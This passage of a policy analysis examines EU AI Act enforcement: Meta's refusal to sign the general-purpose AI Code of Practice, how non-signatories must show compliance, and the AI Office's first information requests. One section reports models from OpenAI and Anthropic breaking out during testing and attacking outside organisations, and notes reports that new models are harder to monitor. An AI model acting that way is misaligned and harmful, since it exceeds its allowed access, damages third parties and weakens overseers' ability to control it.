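The code's detail could also help in the part of X's case that remains open. The Commission was able to prove the breaches behind the fine by timing a search tool or counting rejected applications, but Article 35 contains no comparable test for whether Community Notes reduces disinformation enough. Democracy Reporting International wants the Commission to judge alternatives like Community Notes by whether they work as well as the code commitments they replace. Nearly three years after opening the case, the Commission has not said whether Community Notes meets that or any other standard.

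## What a company must show if it does not sign the AI code

The Commission has been more specific about the AI Code than about Community Notes. It has told companies that do not sign the code, including Meta, what to report and how to explain themselves.

### Meta's refusal

The AI Code came out on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign it. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes his statement that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan objected that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He said this over-reach would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want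 to build on them.

Meta could have signed part of the code. The Commission had already clarified that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

The Commission appears not to have answered Meta by name. According to MLex's summary, its general position was that the code is voluntary but will be the benchmark for showing compliance. The Commission takes the opposite view from Kaplan on legal certainty. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it promises signatories less paperwork and more certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways.

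Kaplan has a point, because the Commission can still find that a signatory has breached the Act even if it has kept its detailed promises under the code. But a company that refuses to sign has the same general duties and no agreed way to meet them, so most providers face more uncertainty by refusing than by signing. Refusing makes more sense for a company that expects the code's details to restrict it more than the law would.

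### Whether the code goes beyond the Act

Kaplan's statement named no measure that goes beyond the AI Act, but the code contains some that may. One is in the copyright chapter. Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. Under Measure 1.4 of the code, signatories also build in safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. Article 53 does not mention outputs, but an output that copies a protected work can also infringe copyright, so a compliance policy that ignored outputs would clearly be incomplete.

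Kaplan's objection is stronger on outside testing, which is optional under the law but the normal practice under the code. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It does not specify who should do the testing, and recital 114 allows for "internal or independent external testing". Under the code's safety chapter, signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators as well as do their own tests. There are exceptions, for example if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

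Both measures demand more than the articles behind them, but each serves a duty in the Act, so "far beyond" is an exaggeration. A code that only repeated the Act would also be of little use. However, the Commission also uses the code as its benchmark for companies that do not sign, which weakens the simplest answer to Meta, that the extra detail binds only signatories.

### Who signed

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It named 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Some signed without enthusiasm. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote that the Act and the code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI".

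Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to Shah in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The choice was unusual because the safety chapter supports the Act's heaviest duties for model providers and is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, while the chapters xAI rejected cover duties that apply to every provider.

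Companies can thus sign everything, part of the code or nothing, and their choice determines how they show compliance with each group of duties.

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Code | Code | Code |
| xAI | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means | Code |
| Meta | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means | Alternative adequate means |

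An April 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories plus xAI, and the September version listed 21 plus xAI. Eight names were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission gives no reason on either list. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not provide general-purpose models. Every large developer on the April list was still there in September, so the change is not evidence that the industry is abandoning the code. Besides Meta, notable absentees include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

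### What the AI Office expects from non-signatories

The AI Act requires a provider that does not sign the code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance but does not describe them. The European Commission gives some detail in its answers to companies' questions about signing. The provider must report the measures it has taken to the AI Office. The Commission also expects it to explain how those measures meet the law, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code.

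The European Commission warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information, and more requests for access to their models so that the AI Office can evaluate them. These requests can come at any point in a model's life, including after the company has modified it. The Commission's reason is that the AI Office knows less about how these companies are complying.

The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code. It also promised that, at the start, the AI Office would presume good faith if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, and would help it to do so. The same answers contain no such promise for companies outside the code. xAI is in both positions because it opted out of part of the code, and a company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

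These answers are guidance and do not change the law. The gap analysis is only an example, so a company could present its case in another form. But if the regulator plans to compare a company's measures with the code, the company has good reason to make the comparison first. It would then have to work through the code line by line, even without making any commitments.

One line of a gap analysis might cover model theft. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure it runs on. Under Commitment 6 of the safety chapter, signatories define the attackers their security should withstand, including outside groups and insiders, and then adopt matching protections.

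Suppose a company that hasn't signed the code encrypts its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), keeps them on isolated servers, and hires specialists to try to break in. It can report no gap in its protection against outside attackers, but it has a gap in its protection against insiders if 40 of its engineers can each copy the weights without anyone's approval.

The company could close this gap by requiring a second person to approve every copy. Or it could argue that it already has equivalent protection, perhaps because its servers block any transfer large enough to contain the weights. It would need evidence, such as a test in which employees tried and failed to get the weights out. The AI Office could accept the argument, ask for more details or decide to check for itself. A signatory with the same weakness would also have to fix it, but would have an agreed standard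 to work towards.

The European Commission confirms that providers may sign the code or withdraw from it at any time, so Meta could still join. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

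The 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not seem to have changed any of the three dates. The changes 高 lists concern other parts of the law. They postpone the rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. They also ban, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material.

For Meta, the extra time covers only older models such as Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, before the duties began. The first of its newer Muse Spark models came out in April 2026, so Meta has had to comply from the day it put any of them on the EU market.

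### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Some accounts give 29 August, but the requests were in the news by the 26th. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". On this reading, even companies that rejected the code have to address what its chapters cover.

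The Commission asked AI developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described these requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

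A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not answer. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. A company that cooperates informally may therefore get fewer formal demands, and signatories have more opportunities to cooperate this way, for example through their taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

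The code's two best-known signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have still come under Commission scrutiny. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

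In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported in late November that the Commission had then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act extends that far.

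Signatories can also fall short on routine duties. OpenAI filed no formal report on the separate "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but does not make it entirely clear how serious an incident has to be.

The public evidence does not yet show whether signing makes a difference. Models from both companies had attacked outside organisations, which would have led any regulator to ask questions. A fair test would need a signatory and a non-signatory with similar records.

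### What is known about Meta

It is not known whether Meta has received a request. When Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. Meta also appears not to have published an account of how it meets the Act without the code. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, since non-signatories do not have to publish the reports they must give the office.

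The lack of visible action against Meta after four months of enforcement is weak evidence that the company will avoid a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, and that under a draft procedure from October 2026, each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

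Meta would not escape the main duties by publishing its models' weights. The Act exempts open-source models from part of Article 53, but not if they carry systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released in September 2026, is almost certainly above that threshold, since the company describes it as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. At its release, Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights.

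Meta has kept some models from European developers before. Its terms for Llama 4 gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights in the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. It has since brought its newer technology to the EU, though later than elsewhere. Muse, an AI agent that can browse the web, manage email and book appointments, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and reached Britain in November. It runs on Muse Spark, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the coming EU launch, according to Κωστάκη's *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (2026). Meta announced the EU launch on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026).

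The AI Act may have played no part in the three-month delay, since Meta is subject to several other EU laws. But now that Muse is on sale in the EU, Meta must be able to show the AI Office how Muse Spark complies with Article 53, and almost certainly with Article 55 too.

Meta accepts some voluntary commitments on AI. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Meta was the last large US developer that had not agreed to federal reviews of its models. In September it joined the White House accord described in *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (Euronews, 2026). By 1 August it had also signed a different EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026). That code works similarly, in that signing makes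 it easier for a company to defend its use of AI. Meta therefore seems to object to the terms of the general-purpose code rather than to all EU codes.
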